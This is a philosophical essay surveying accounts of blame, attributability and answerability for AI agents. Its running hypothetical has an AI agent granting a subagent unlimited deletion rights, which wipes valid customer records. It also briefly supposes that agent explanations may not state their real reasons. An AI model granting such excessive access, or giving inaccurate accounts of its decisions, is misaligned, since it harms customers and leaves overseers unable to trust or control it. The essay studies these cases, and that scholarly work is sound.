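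Hubbs's account requires that disavowing something be an exercise of judgment, as when the thief sees that he had no good reason to steal. If an AI agent apologises for any decision that a user challenges, including the good ones, its apology for the deletion rights is no evidence that it judged them unjustified. The company could test for this by challenging a decision it knows to be sound.

Hubbs separates asking "Why?" from blaming, because a question isn't a judgment. The company can therefore question its agent before deciding whether to criticise it. But this distinction doesn't support exempting the agent from blame altogether, since Hubbs would let us blame an agent that can neither defend its decision nor bring itself to disavow it. He also gives an example in which anger makes sense without answerability. If a new puppy destroys your couch, it makes sense to be angry with it, scold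 it and train it, but not to ask it to justify itself. Some philosophers think it makes sense to blame AI systems even if they are no better at justifying themselves than the puppy.

### What blaming an AI system can do

Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, deny that blaming AI is pointless. They consider systems that represent how things are, have goals, and act on both, and assume that many existing systems meet this minimal standard. Toddlers and many animals meet it too, so meeting it doesn't settle whether a system deserves blame. They ask whether blaming such systems would still do enough of the valuable things that blaming people does. If so, we have some reason to do it, though other reasons may outweigh that one. Altehenger and Menges count anger, silent resentment and even calmly ending an online friendship as blame.

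They begin with retribution, which means making the guilty suffer as they deserve. They doubt that blame can do this to an AI system, because current systems probably have no painful experiences, and it is unclear how blame could harm them otherwise. They also doubt that making the guilty suffer is valuable in itself, so they don't consider this much of a loss.

Blame can also change how its target behaves. An AI system could pass complaints to a human supervisor who adjusts its priorities, or it could learn from them directly. Altehenger and Menges see technical difficulties but no obstacle in principle. They even think an AI system might respond better than a person, because it wouldn't give in to temptation after learning its lesson or start blaming someone else. But this is a weak argument for blame in particular, because a company could correct its agent just as well with a neutral error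 report.

Another function of blame is to start a conversation about whether someone acted wrongly. The target can explain herself, learn how others see her conduct and ask for forgiveness. Altehenger and Menges thought the language models of the time could not take part properly, because they couldn't explain or justify how they reached their decisions. But people also discuss the wrongs of American slaveholders, who can no longer reply, and learn from doing so. In the same way, people could discuss what was wrong with a self-driving car that put speed before pedestrians' safety, even if the car couldn't join in.

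Pedestrians who blame the car are also protesting. They stand up for their own safety and put on record that the car's priorities are unacceptable. The car doesn't need to understand them, just as people can protest against a dictator who will never hear of it.

People also signal their commitment to a norm by blaming someone. Someone who angrily objects to a racist joke shows the victim that she is on his side, and shows bystanders what sort of person she is. Blame is a fairly reliable signal because it is often close to automatic and therefore hard to fake. Altehenger and Menges imagine a robot waiter that serves white customers first. Many diners would want to object at once, and their objection would reassure the customers the robot had kept waiting.

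Finally, blame helps people manage their relationships. On Scanlon's view, which the paper adopts, a relationship is a set of attitudes and expectations that one party can revise when the other falls short. An employer may stop trusting a careless butler with the staff plan. Scanlon also applies the idea to organisations, for example when the authorities revoke a ferry company's licence after a fatal accident. If an AI system that draws up the staff plan starts neglecting it to search for bargains, users can stop relying on the system. Similarly, the company in the customer-records example could stop letting its agent choose a subagent's permissions.

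Several of these functions require little or nothing of the target. The argument therefore holds largely regardless of how capable AI systems turn out to be, but this also limits what it can establish. A crowd that denounces an innocent man can show solidarity with a victim, but it is still mistaken to blame him.

The argument is also of limited use to Smith. She thinks blaming something involves demanding a justification from it, so blame makes sense only if its target is answerable. But the pedestrians in the example can protest against a car that could never justify anything. If their protest counts as blame, then blame can have a point even when its target isn't answerable, and the usefulness of blaming an AI system doesn't show that the system is answerable.

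### Having a point and being blameworthy

Altehenger and Menges distinguish whether blaming an AI system makes sense from whether the system is blameworthy, and say that either could be true without the other. They give the example that it may sometimes be permissible to blame children because doing so does good, even though children aren't fully blameworthy. Blame is fully appropriate only if it is also fitting and deserved.

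Blaming a system that isn't blameworthy might let the people who are blameworthy escape blame. The authors acknowledge that this danger can outweigh their argument, which gives only one reason for blaming AI. They also reply that in some cases no person will be blameworthy. In other cases, a victim may need immediate support while the real culprit is out of reach, and they think it may then be right to blame the system.

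Some evidence supports the worry. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) studied how people assign blame when humans and autonomous machines act together. They found that blame depended on who had violated a norm, not on whether the violator was human or machine. In one of their studies, people who blamed one agent more blamed the other less. If people treat AI agents that create subagents in the same way, a company could deflect criticism by pointing to its agent's bad decision. The research describes how people assign blame, so it can't show whether any machine deserves it.

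Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, think AI systems cannot be responsible, because they lack intention, moral understanding and the ability to make amends. But they regard public blame of AI as evidence of what has gone wrong. When people say they don't know how a system works, the problem may be a lack of transparency. When they say it overruled them, the problem may be a lack of human control, and when they call it unethical, it may have violated shared norms. Killoran and Park would use each complaint to trace the failure to designers, institutions or regulators. Their article is an opinion piece and doesn't test whether this would help investigators find causes they would otherwise miss.

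### The case that some AI systems are blameworthy

*How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* (Altehenger, Menges and Schulte 2024) argues that some current or near-future AI systems are blameworthy in the attributability sense. That is, it can be fitting to ascribe a bad trait to such a system because of what it did, and to disapprove of its conduct. This kind of blame involves no resentment and doesn't imply that the system deserves punishment.

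Their main example compares two taxi drivers. Travis is human and cares only about profit. One night he finds a man lying in a narrow lane, sees that stopping would delay him and that nobody is watching, and runs the man over. Tesber, a self-driving taxi with the same goal and the same information, does the same thing. Travis is plainly ruthless. They ask what difference between the two could make him blameworthy but not Tesber.

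One might object that Travis really doesn't care about the man, whereas Tesber doesn't care only in a metaphorical sense. The paper responds with a theory by Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, on which caring about something means desiring it for its own sake. An agent is blameworthy if a desire for something bad, or the lack of a desire for something good, explains what it did. Unlike Shoemaker's account of character, this theory doesn't rely on emotional dispositions.

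The authors then consider four theories of desire. On the first, a desire is a disposition to do whatever one believes will bring something about. On the second, it is a state whose function is to cause such behaviour, and designers can give a machine states with functions. On the third, which Arpaly and Schroeder favour, an agent desires something if its learning system is set up so that representing that thing makes a reward signal more likely. The authors think AI systems can have desires on all three theories. On the fourth, a desire is a disposition to feel pleasure or displeasure, and the authors consider it an open question whether AI systems can have desires in that sense.

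They must also show that a missing desire explains what Tesber did. We can say that the crops failed because the rains did not arrive, but not because aliens didn't grant every creature eternal life. The difference is that the rains could easily have come. Similarly, Tesber's designers could easily have given it a desire not to kill people, and it would then have stopped. They think the argument doesn't extend to dogs and toddlers because dogs and toddlers couldn't easily have had such a desire.

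Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä object that a robot resembles a manipulated person, because engineers choose its goals. Altehenger and colleagues reply that Travis would be ruthless even if evil neuroscientists had made him so, though punishing him might then be unfair. Shoemaker makes a similar argument about a terrible upbringing.

The argument is harder to apply to the agent that granted unlimited deletion rights. Tesber has one fixed goal while driving, whereas a language model takes on whatever task its user gives it. If the agent ignored the risk to customers only because its instructions stressed speed, its desire for speed may depend on a more basic desire to follow instructions. The company could test this by running the same task with instructions to protect the records. If the agent still granted the subagent unlimited rights, the carelessness would more plausibly be its own.

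Smith couldn't simply adopt this argument, because she holds that responsibility requires evaluative judgments, and its authors decline to claim that AI systems can make normative judgments. They reject her unified account because it would imply that a system that is blameworthy in their sense is blameworthy in every other sense too, which they find implausible. Their case for AI blameworthiness therefore depends on there being more than one kind of responsibility, which Smith denies.

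### Whether blame is empty if its target cannot be harmed

Some philosophers think AI systems cannot be blamed, because blaming is a way of harming and nothing can harm an AI system. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asked whom we should hold responsible when an autonomous weapon is involved in an atrocity. He argued that we could not punish the weapon unless it could suffer. A machine that could suffer would need protection just as soldiers do, which would defeat the purpose of sending it in their place.

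John Danaher points out that people want to see a wrongdoer suffer, but when a robot causes harm there may be nobody who deserves to. He calls this a "retribution gap". *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) replies that we should not trust the retributive intuitions behind the gap. If that is right, an unsatisfied desire for retribution doesn't show that anything is missing from our moral response to the robot.

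Altehenger and Menges accept that blame probably can't harm current AI systems, but they deny that this makes blaming them pointless. Only retribution requires harm. A pedestrian can protest, signal her values or stop relying on a car without hurting it. They also argue that the lack of harm counts in favour of blaming AI. It is usually wrong to blame someone who isn't blameworthy because blame hurts her and she doesn't deserve it, but this reason doesn't apply to an AI system if blame can't hurt it.

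Rudy-Hiller gives further reasons to separate blame from harm. People choose to impose a fine, but they can't choose to resent someone. They become resentful when they judge that the person has shown them ill will. They may even want that person to suffer without being prepared to cause the suffering. These reasons wouldn't persuade someone who accepts Rosen's account of resentment, on which the target must deserve to suffer, though even a supporter of that account could think it correct to criticise the system's decision.

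The claim that blame cannot harm an AI system is open to doubt. Altehenger and Menges say that something can be harmful because it frustrates desires, and they are sympathetic to the idea that AI systems have desires, though they think it would be anthropomorphic to assume that blame generally frustrates them. But the companion paper describes a computer-game agent that learns from a player's positive feedback, and concludes that, on the reward theory, the agent desires that feedback for its own sake. Developers train many language models partly on people's ratings of their answers. If that training gives a model a similar desire, blame could frustrate it, and it would again matter whether the model was blameworthy.

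## The view that answerability is a duty to explain

Shoemaker and Smith disagree about blame, but both think people are answerable only for what reflects their judgment. Other philosophers use "answerability" to mean a duty to explain, which a person can have even if what happened doesn't reflect her judgment.

### Owing an explanation

This sense of answerability comes largely from Antony Duff, a philosopher of criminal law. He says that to be answerable is to owe certain other people an explanation, and he doesn't require that the person be a suitable target for particular feelings. Whether to blame the person depends on what they say. *Should Care Robots Answer?* (Kropf, 2026) quotes Duff's remark that we may reasonably blame someone who has no exculpatory explanation, or only an inadequate one. Similarly, the defendant in a criminal trial answers the charge before the court decides whether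 to convict.

Only people with standing can demand the explanation. The friend who missed her flight can insist that Anna explain why she was late. Anna does not owe an explanation to a stranger who overhears them, even if he is curious.

A duty to explain is easier to separate from blame than answerability in Shoemaker's sense, because an agent could have the duty without having judged badly or being able to feel regret. Smith's argument doesn't rule out this separation, since the duty can concern something that reflects no evaluative judgment. Suppose the subagent deleted the 1,200 valid customer records because of a database fault that nobody could have foreseen. The creating agent's decision would not deserve criticism, but the customers could still want an explanation of it. The creating agent might owe them one, if it can have duties at all.

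### Why nobody can volunteer for blame

In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener extends Duff's idea to harm caused by AI. He writes about people who answer for AI systems and doesn't suggest that the systems should answer for themselves. He had argued earlier that people can make themselves answerable for such harm simply by declaring that they are.

That earlier argument began with a proposal by Champagne and Tonkens for closing the responsibility gap that autonomous weapons might open. They wanted commanders to accept, as a condition of the post, blame and punishment for whatever the weapons later did. They compared such a commander to a patient who consents to an operation and so takes on some of its risks.

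Kiener objects that blame presupposes fault. If a commander sent the weapon out with careless orders, she is already blameworthy and her declaration adds nothing. If she took every reasonable care, blaming her is unfitting whatever she declared, just as people can't make it fitting to hate them by announcing that they deserve it.

Champagne and Tonkens might appeal to strict liability, under which the law penalises people without proof of fault. But strict liability mostly covers minor offences with little stigma, and it usually falls on whoever gains most from a dangerous activity. A commander who answered for a massacre would face enormous stigma, and she isn't the one who gains most from the war. It would be fairer to let her decide case by case whether to accept liability, but then she could refuse, and again nobody would be responsible.

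The objection applies equally to AI agents. A developer could easily train an agent to write "I accept full blame for anything my subagents do" whenever it starts one. If the agent wasn't a fitting target of blame before, writing this sentence wouldn't make it one.

### The interest in being owed an answer

People can explain themselves without having been at fault, so Kiener thinks they can take on a duty to explain where they couldn't take on blame. They can take on this duty even after the harm has happened.

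He models this on promising. According to David Owens, someone who receives a promise gains control over what the promiser is obliged to do, because she can hold him to it or release him. Owens thinks promises bind because they serve people's interests in having this kind of control over others and in being able to give it to them.

Kiener finds a similar interest in people who have suffered harm. They want an explanation, but they also want somebody to owe them one. Being owed an explanation marks what happened to them as something that calls for acknowledgement, not just as bad luck or an insurance claim. It also gives them a say in what happens next, since they can press for the answer or drop the matter. If one customer gets a description of the deletion because the company happened to publish it, and another gets the same description because she demanded it and the company had to reply,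 only the second had a claim on the company.

The person who takes on the duty benefits too, because she can comfort people she has harmed and repair her relationship with them. Kiener also argues from Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that correct moral principles are those that nobody could reasonably reject. He thinks nobody could reasonably reject a principle that lets people make themselves answerable in this way, because it greatly helps those harmed and imposes little on anyone else.

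Not everyone can take on the duty. If a passer-by claimed responsibility for the deleted records, the customers might find it insulting, or suspect him of shielding someone. Kiener therefore restricts this power to people involved in developing or using the system. He thinks taking on the duty is most valuable when the person's conduct was close to the harm in time or place, or made an important contribution to it.

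One might object that if the customers' interest is so strong, somebody already owes them an explanation and no declaration is needed. Kiener replies that wanting someone to have an obligation doesn't create one. A man may want his neighbour to be obliged to paint his house, but that doesn't oblige her to do it. The customers' need for information might oblige anyone who has the information to help, but this would be a general duty to be helpful, which gives the customers no claim on a particular person. It also couldn't require an apology, because a person who apologises admits that she was responsible.

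If the duty is voluntary, perhaps nobody will take it on. Kiener suggests making it a condition of certain jobs. Champagne and Tonkens wanted to do the same with blame, but an obligation to explain is a much lighter burden than liability to punishment. A company could, for instance, require the engineer who lets an agent start subagents to accept a duty to explain to customers what those subagents are permitted to do.

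### Strict moral answerability

In his later paper, Kiener argues that people often owe an answer without having declared anything. He proposes that a person is morally answerable for a harm if she caused it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm. He calls this answerability strict because it doesn't require fault. His main example is Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child through no fault of his own.

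The driver can answer briefly that he did his best and that the accident was beyond his control. He owes the family this answer even if they already know it, because they are entitled to hear it from him. Under strict answerability, a driver who took every care can avoid blame by saying so, whereas under strict liability his care would make no difference.

Shoemaker denies that the driver is answerable, since the accident doesn't reflect his judgment. Kiener argues that he is, drawing on the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that reasons persist when people fail to act on them. A parent who can't take her children to the beach today has a reason to take them tomorrow, or to make it up to them some other way. Kiener thinks an obligation to guard against harm also persists when precautions fail. It would be disrespectful for the driver to walk away as though the accident had nothing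 to do with him, and answering to the family is a large part of the next best thing he can do.

Kiener presents this as the best explanation of our reactions to such cases, but says the argument isn't conclusive. A critic could agree that the driver should speak to the family but see this as decency rather than a further kind of moral responsibility. Who is right may not matter much for the customers, as long as they get a real claim to an answer.

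Kiener's two conditions make many people answerable when AI causes harm. In one of his examples, Carol designs a car's software to speed up on clear roads, and it mistakes a brief gap in the fog for safe conditions. Dan, who owns the car, has fitted fuel-saving tyres with less grip. The car crashes, though neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused a crash. Kiener thinks both Carol and Dan must answer. Someone who contributed less may have a weaker obligation to answer, but still has one. If Carol had only designed a backup system that never ran, she would not have contributed to the crash and would not have to answer for it.

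He concludes that AI creates an abundance of responsibility, which is a problem because questioning everyone involved is impractical and singling out a few seems unjust. If someone volunteers to answer, questioning her is not unjust, because she has given others permission. In the customer-records example, the people who might owe an answer include whoever approved the agent, whoever built its deletion tool and whoever decided that it could set a subagent's permissions. They might all owe one whether or not the agent does.

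### Answering without blame or wrongdoing

Some philosophers have separated answering from blame for reasons unrelated to AI. Westlund, in *Answerability Without Blame?*, distinguishes blame as an attitude from blaming as something people do with words. She criticises the kind of blaming that judges the wrongdoer himself and treats him as deserving hostility. Such blaming tends to end the conversation, which is especially destructive in therapy. A therapist can often do more good by holding a patient answerable without condemning him, and Westlund thinks the same may be true outside therapy.

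Her argument shows that people can demand an answer without blaming harshly. But it concerns wrongdoers who could be blamed, and she wants others to treat them as moral peers and partners in dialogue. It might be harder for an AI agent to qualify as a moral peer than as a target for a reprimand.

Tannenbaum (2018), in *Moral Responsibility without Wrongdoing or Blame*, describes a case close to Anna's. Mary has promised to collect her neighbour from the airport. She leaves in plenty of time but forgets an announcement about roadworks, gets stuck in traffic, and arrives after the neighbour has paid for an expensive taxi. Mary has always remembered such announcements before, so she has no reason to write this one down. Tannenbaum contrasts her with a nurse who trusts his memory too much, doesn't write down the doctor's instructions and gives a patient the wrong dose. The nurse is to blame because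 his mistake comes from overconfidence. Mary's lapse doesn't come from any fault of hers, and Tannenbaum thinks she did nothing wrong.

Mary still has something to make up for. If she had been obliged only to try, she would have met her obligation and would have no more reason to apologise than someone who arrived on time. Tannenbaum treats this need to make amends as the sign that Mary is responsible. Mary also has to speak to the neighbour herself, even if a mutual friend has already explained everything.

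Something similar could happen with a creating agent. Suppose it almost always limits a subagent's deletion rights but once leaves the limit out, and nothing about how it weighs risks explains the lapse. The omission wouldn't reflect its judgment, so the agent wouldn't be answerable for it in Shoemaker's sense. On Tannenbaum's account, the agent could still be responsible, but only if it was morally obliged to limit those rights and able to do so. Its record suggests that it was able, but it is much harder to establish whether software has moral obligations at all.

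### What the creating agent would need

The creating agent can itself owe the answer only if it can have obligations. Agents have instructions, and the harness can force them to follow some of these. An obligation is different, because someone who has one ought to act on it even if nobody forces her to.

Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, offers a way to close this gap. She argues that our actual practices of responsibility reflect and cultivate a fairly modest kind of moral agency, and that some robots are capable of it. If engineers can build robots that follow moral rules, those robots could be responsible enough to belong to the moral community, though holding them to account might require different arrangements. On that view, an agent that reliably explained itself to the people it affected might count as having a duty to do so. *Moral zombies*, which denies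 that algorithms are moral agents, adopts Gary Watson's stricter view that a moral agent must be self-governing and answerable to others. An agent disposed to explain itself would not obviously meet that standard.

A duty to explain raises a further difficulty if the agent is supposed to be exempt from blame. In his earlier argument, Kiener counts people as at fault if they fail, without justification or excuse, to do something they are required to do. Suppose the creating agent owes the customers an explanation and refuses to give it. By this standard the agent is at fault, and the customers could apparently blame it for refusing even if they couldn't blame it for the deletion. This isn't a problem for Kiener, because he is writing about people, whom others can blame. But anyone who wants an AI agent to have duties without being open to blame has to explain what makes a breach of them more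 than a malfunction. The company could withdraw the agent's permissions, but it would do the same with a faulty program that had no duties.

The duty to explain is therefore easy to separate from blame for the original harm, but much harder to separate from blame for refusing to explain.

The agent must also stand in the right relation to the people harmed. It easily passes Kiener's test of involvement, because it chose the subagent's permissions and nobody was closer to that decision. But the customers have dealt only with the company, and most of them cannot question the agent. Kiener also wants people to be able to release whoever owes them an answer. A developer could set up an agent to stop preparing an explanation once a customer says she no longer wants it. It is unclear whether she would then have released the agent from a duty or just cancelled a task.

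Answering also brings obligations such as apologising, checking on the people harmed and preventing a repeat. Current agents can do several of these things if they have the tools. The creating agent might restore the records from a backup, write to the customers and narrow the permissions in a saved subagent definition, probably faster than a manager could. It can also produce an explanation, though this may not give its real reasons.

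An apology is more difficult. The agent can write one, but if it bears no responsibility, the apology can at most express regret. If the agent also feels nothing, the apology doesn't express regret either.

The agent may also no longer be running when the customers ask. The company could start a new session of the same model, give it the log and have it explain the decision. But unless the two sessions count as one agent, the new one would be like the friend who explains on Mary's behalf. This problem would be common in the variant where the agent trains a smaller model and the deletion happens two weeks later.

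### Care robots that answer

Kropf argues that care robots can already be answerable in a limited sense without being accountable. In his main example, a robot called NAO leads a group discussion in a care home and reveals private information about a resident, Tom. If another resident had done this, Tom could demand an explanation. Kropf thinks Tom can demand one from NAO too, because it has affected his interests in the same way. Other residents and staff may also have good reasons to ask, since they rely on the robot.

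NAO can owe an explanation without having intended any harm. In Kropf's example, a robot bumps into a nurse, who knocks into a patient and makes her spill hot coffee on herself. The patient is entitled to ask the nurse why he did it, even though he will answer that he didn't mean to. If she could demand explanations only for intentional acts, she would have to know whether he meant to do it before she could ask him why.

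NAO still needs something to give as a reason. Kropf points out that care robots select actions according to programmed priorities and learned patterns, and he treats these as functional equivalents of reasons. They guide what the robot does and can serve as the content of an explanation.

Kropf holds that a morally good explanation must also be sincere and oriented towards acceptable moral standards. People can build the standards into the robot, but sincerity in the full sense requires reflection and moral commitment, which current systems lack. At most, a robot's explanation can reliably report the processes that guided its action. Kropf also denies that care robots are accountable, because they feel no remorse and cannot meaningfully accept sanctions. But according to the University of Graz's notice *Kropf, Spöck und Werner* (2026), he and two colleagues argue elsewhere that care robots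 are suitable addressees of "thin blame", though this doesn't imply that they are moral agents.

Kropf makes a good case that Tom is entitled to an explanation and that it makes sense to put the question to NAO, but it doesn't follow that NAO owes him the explanation. The care home might owe it, and could use the robot to find out what happened. Kropf objects that questioning only the designers would neglect the robot's own contribution. That is a reason to consult the robot, but investigators consult a flight recorder for similar reasons without thinking it has a duty to the passengers.

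Kropf would probably reply that people can put their demand to NAO itself, and that its response has a place in their practice of asking for and giving reasons. He accepts that his account looks circular, because treating something as answerable helps make it answerable. But if the practice largely determines what is answerable, it is hard to see how people could ever be mistaken in demanding answers from a machine, and surely they sometimes could be.

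### Whether an AI agent can give people what they are owed

Even a complete and accurate explanation might be inadequate if it came from an AI agent. Susienka raises a similar problem about decisions in *Bearing the Moral Weight*. She thinks a defendant sentenced to life in prison deserves a decision from a person who appreciates what it means for that particular life. She calls this bearing the moral weight of the decision. It is part of recognition respect, Stephen Darwall's term for the respect people are entitled to simply as human moral agents.

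Susienka thinks this respect would be missing even if an AI system always reached the same conclusions as human experts. She accepts that many AI systems are agents in a rudimentary sense, since they pursue goals and respond to their surroundings. But they lack self-consciousness, emotion, and the shared vulnerability that lets one person feel compassion for another. She therefore defends a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, particularly where someone such as a doctor or judge already has duties to the person concerned.

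The argument extends to explanations, because Kiener thinks harmed people want acknowledgement as well as information. Suppose a hospital's AI agent starts a subagent to schedule operations, and the subagent drops a patient from the list, so she loses four months of treatment. The creating agent tells her exactly why it let the subagent remove names without a check. She might believe every word and still feel that nobody had answered to her. A more detailed explanation wouldn't help, because she isn't missing any facts.

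One reply is that the hospital's patient needs to know what happened, to have the operation, and to have someone acknowledge what she went through. The agent may be able to help with the first two, and may have information that nobody else has. A doctor can provide the acknowledgement. The objection therefore gives the hospital a strong reason not to let the agent's answer replace a human one, but no reason to stop asking the agent. The objection is also weaker when less is at stake. For example, a customer who has lost her purchase history may want it restored and not care much who explains the loss.

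This reply seems right, but it changes the position it defends. Kiener distinguished getting an explanation from being owed one, and the reply shows only that an AI agent can help someone get one. Unless the agent can have obligations of its own, the hospital owes the patient the explanation, and questioning the agent is one way to prepare it. The duty to explain would then apply to the creation of AI agents, but no AI agent would have that duty.

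The human part of the answer would also take work. Susienka argues that a person who reports an AI system's conclusion without endorsing it as her own hasn't taken responsibility for it. Similarly, a doctor who only read the agent's explanation aloud wouldn't have answered to the patient. The doctor would have to understand why the subagent could remove names unchecked, and be prepared to say whether the hospital should have allowed it.

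## The view that AI agents cannot answer for anything

If the hospital owes the patient an explanation and its AI agent owes her nothing, the agent is only a source of information. Sceptics think every AI agent is only a source of information and isn't answerable in any sense. They argue that the agent that granted unlimited deletion rights made no judgment that anyone could question, so the company shouldn't treat its reply as an answer.

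### Whether a language model chooses anything

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that only an agent that can make commitments can be morally responsible. Such an agent treats its actions as its own, so it can stand by them or repudiate them. It also has thoughts that mean something to it. Someone who thinks "There is a dog in the yard" is mistaken if there is no dog. A thermometer that shows 22°C in a colder room is faulty rather than mistaken, because its display is about temperature only for the people who read it. Philosophers call the person's kind of meaning intrinsic intentionality and the thermometer's derived intentionality.

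Keshet thinks language models are like the thermometer. A model computes a probability for each token, a word or piece of a word, that could come next. Software then picks one, often partly at random, and the process repeats, so the same prompt can produce different results. Suppose the company reran the customer-records task ten times, and the agent granted unlimited deletion rights in seven runs and narrower rights in three. Keshet says the agent would not have chosen between them, because random selection from a learned distribution doesn't involve endorsing one option over another.

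He takes the same view of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. A reasoning model may produce several solutions and select the most frequent one, but he denies that it understands them as competing reasons. It may also generate a claim that people ought to keep their promises in one conversation and a justification for breaking them in another, with no ability to reconcile the two. If he is right, the creating agent can't even disavow its decision in Hubbs's sense, because disavowal also requires judgment.

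The point about sampling is correct, but it does little to settle whether a model makes judgments. Developers can turn off the randomness so that the model always picks the most probable token, and people could still ask whether it had judged anything. Keshet himself holds that free will depends on responding to reasons and owning one's actions, not on being unpredictable. Whether a model judges depends on whether the computation that makes one option more probable than another involves weighing reasons.

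His account of that computation relies heavily on a description of training in which models learn to predict the next token of human-written text and sampling happens only afterwards. This leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own attempts and is rewarded for the better ones. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, objects more generally that arguing this way confuses a model's training objective with the mechanism the model uses to achieve it. The best way to predict text about databases, for example, may be to represent what happens when someone deletes a record. That wouldn't show that the representation means anything to the model. But a statistical process can still respond to reasons, just as a person can weigh her options even though her neurons are only firing.

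Functionalists identify mental states by their causal roles. Keshet replies that behaving like an agent doesn't establish that a system's states are meaningful for it. That seems right, but his conclusion requires the stronger claim that they aren't meaningful for it, which his reply doesn't establish.

### The attitude people take to objects

Tollon (2022), in *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes*, argues that Strawson's objective attitude is appropriate towards AI under all three of Shoemaker's kinds of responsibility. An AI system has no character to admire or disdain, because any values it stands for come from the people who designed and deployed it. It isn't accountable either, because it can't weigh other people's interests or take their perspective. A man whose phone fails just as he is ordering discounted running shoes may well be angry, but taking revenge on the phone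 would make no sense.

Tollon discusses answerability using the example of medical diagnostic tools, whose "advice" doctors may follow. Such a tool can at most give a technical explanation of how it reached its output, whereas a justification has to show that the output was appropriate by standards from outside the system. Tollon thinks AI systems cannot justify anything, so they have no judgment that could be good or bad. The doctor does have judgment, and the tool's output is part of the information she uses.

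He limits his claims to the AI systems of 2022. The creating agent is harder to describe in this way. If the company asks about the deletion rights, the agent can write a paragraph that compares the options, mentions the customers' interest in their records and concedes that a limit would have been better. That paragraph has the form of a justification rather than a technical explanation, so a sceptic now has to say why it isn't a justification.

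Tollon allows that machines might give a more modest kind of answer, which Tigard calls "technological answerability". A streaming service could tell a viewer that it recommended a series because of her viewing history or a sponsorship deal. Such answers might satisfy people psychologically without being adequate for moral responsibility. Tollon worries that companies could use them to gloss over ethical problems in the design of their systems.

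### The argument from speech

One reason to deny that the agent's paragraph is a justification comes from the philosopher of language Robert Brandom, who describes language as a game of giving and asking for reasons. *Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) explains that, on Brandom's account, a speaker who asserts something undertakes a commitment. Her listeners keep score by tracking what follows from her claim and whether she is entitled to make it.

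Suppose an employee says, "I gave the contractor full deletion rights because the duplicates were exact copies." She is now committed to the claim that they were exact copies, and to whatever follows from it. A colleague can show her two records that differ and ask her to explain. If she can't, she is no longer entitled to the claim, and her colleagues may rely less on what she says next. She keeps track of their claims in the same way.

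Fenoglio thinks the creating agent makes no commitment when it writes the same sentence. People can check the sentence, act on it or reject it, but the model doesn't track anyone's commitments, including its own. If someone relies on the sentence and it turns out to be false, the people who endorsed the output or deployed the system bear the consequences. The sceptic can therefore argue that an AI agent only produces text in the form of an answer, because answering for a decision means asserting one's reasons and standing by them, and nobody can hold an AI agent to its assertions.

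The argument also applies to what agents tell each other. Fenoglio holds that conventions that emerge among interacting models don't have the standing of norms unless people take them up at some stage of oversight. By the same reasoning, a subagent that tells its creating agent it has removed only duplicates hasn't given its word, and its report has no standing until someone at the company reads it.

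Löhr's *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* discusses several similar arguments about things people do by speaking, such as asserting, promising and ordering. These speech acts create obligations to particular people, as Anna's promise did to her friend. According to Löhr, Philip Nickel thinks it absurd to hold a computer accountable for a promise or an assertion. Van Woudenberg, Ranalli and Bracker argue that ChatGPT cannot assert anything, because it cannot take responsibility for the truth of what it says. Butlin and Viebahn consider the view that asserters must be open to sanctions. People who assert falsehoods lose credibility, which is bad for them. A chatbot can also lose its users' trust, but this isn't bad for it if it has no interests.

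Some of these philosophers treat a chatbot as a proxy that speaks on behalf of the people or companies behind it. Löhr rejects this for the more sophisticated systems. He imagines a household assistant, Alexa 2.0, that is still learning its owner's habits. The owner tells it to turn on the oven at six and comes home to cold food. Amazon sold her a working product, warned her that it would make mistakes, and couldn't control what it learned, so Löhr thinks she can't properly blame Amazon. He concludes that either such systems don't really speak, in which case we have no words for what they do, or we should broaden our notion of responsibility to include some of them, and he prefers the second option.

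A sceptic can accept the first option more easily than Löhr suggests. Drivers say their satnav told them to turn left, and nobody thinks the satnav made an assertion that it must defend. The oven example also depends on a buyer who agreed to a learning period. The customers whose records disappeared never agreed to one, so the company could hardly excuse itself by saying its agent was still learning.

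The argument from speech has a different weakness, because Shoemaker and Smith ask whether a decision reflects an agent's judgment, not whether the agent can make assertions about it afterwards. If a manager approves full deletion rights and dies the next day, she will never explain the decision, but it still reflected her judgment. An AI agent that cannot assert anything might likewise have judged badly when it granted the rights. The argument is a stronger objection to the idea that the agent has a duty to explain, because text that doesn't count as an answer can't fulfil that duty. A follower of Brandom could reply that judging is a way of making a commitment, so whatever can't commit itself can't judge, but this reply relies on a disputed theory of judgment.

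It is also unclear whether AI agents will always be excluded from the social practice of making commitments. According to Fenoglio, to undertake a commitment is to occupy a position in that practice, so no test of a model's abilities could show that it had done so. Someone in that position can face challenges and sanctions, and bears the consequences when she loses her entitlement to a claim. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give AI systems such a position. The company could partly do this by recording its agent's claims, challenging the doubtful ones and withdrawing permissions if too many turned out to be false. But if nothing is bad for the agent, it is hard to see how it would bear the consequences.

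### Who answers instead

Sceptics still think that harmed people should get an answer. Keshet leaves responsibility with designers, deployers, users and institutions. Tollon describes a system's explanation as a transfer of knowledge to a person, usually an expert, who can then use it properly. On this view, the company would still question its agent after the deletion, but it would treat the reply like an error log and check it against other records. Someone at the company would then explain to the customers why the company had let software set another program's permissions.

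*Responsible Agency Through Answerability* (Hatherall, Vallor and colleagues, 2023) proposes designing autonomous systems so that the people responsible for them can answer to those affected. An organisation's structure often makes this difficult, so the paper outlines a prototype dialogue agent intended to help. The agent could help a company's staff find out what happened and respond to customers, but the staff would still be the ones who answer.

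A drawback of this arrangement is that there may be nobody who can give a reason for a particular choice. The company can explain why it let an agent choose the permissions, but perhaps nobody there compared unlimited deletion rights with a limit on deletions. In that case, no person had a reason for preferring one to the other. If the agent made no judgment either, the choice of unlimited rights has only a causal explanation.

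A sceptic can compare an AI agent to lightning. When lightning strikes a house, the owner can ask the builder why there was no lightning rod, but she can't ask anyone to justify the lightning's striking her house instead of her neighbour's. The comparison is less convincing if the agent's choices vary sensibly with what is at stake. An agent might give the agents it creates narrower access rights when the records they handle are important, whereas lightning strikes a house regardless of who is inside.

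### Evidence that models respond to reasons

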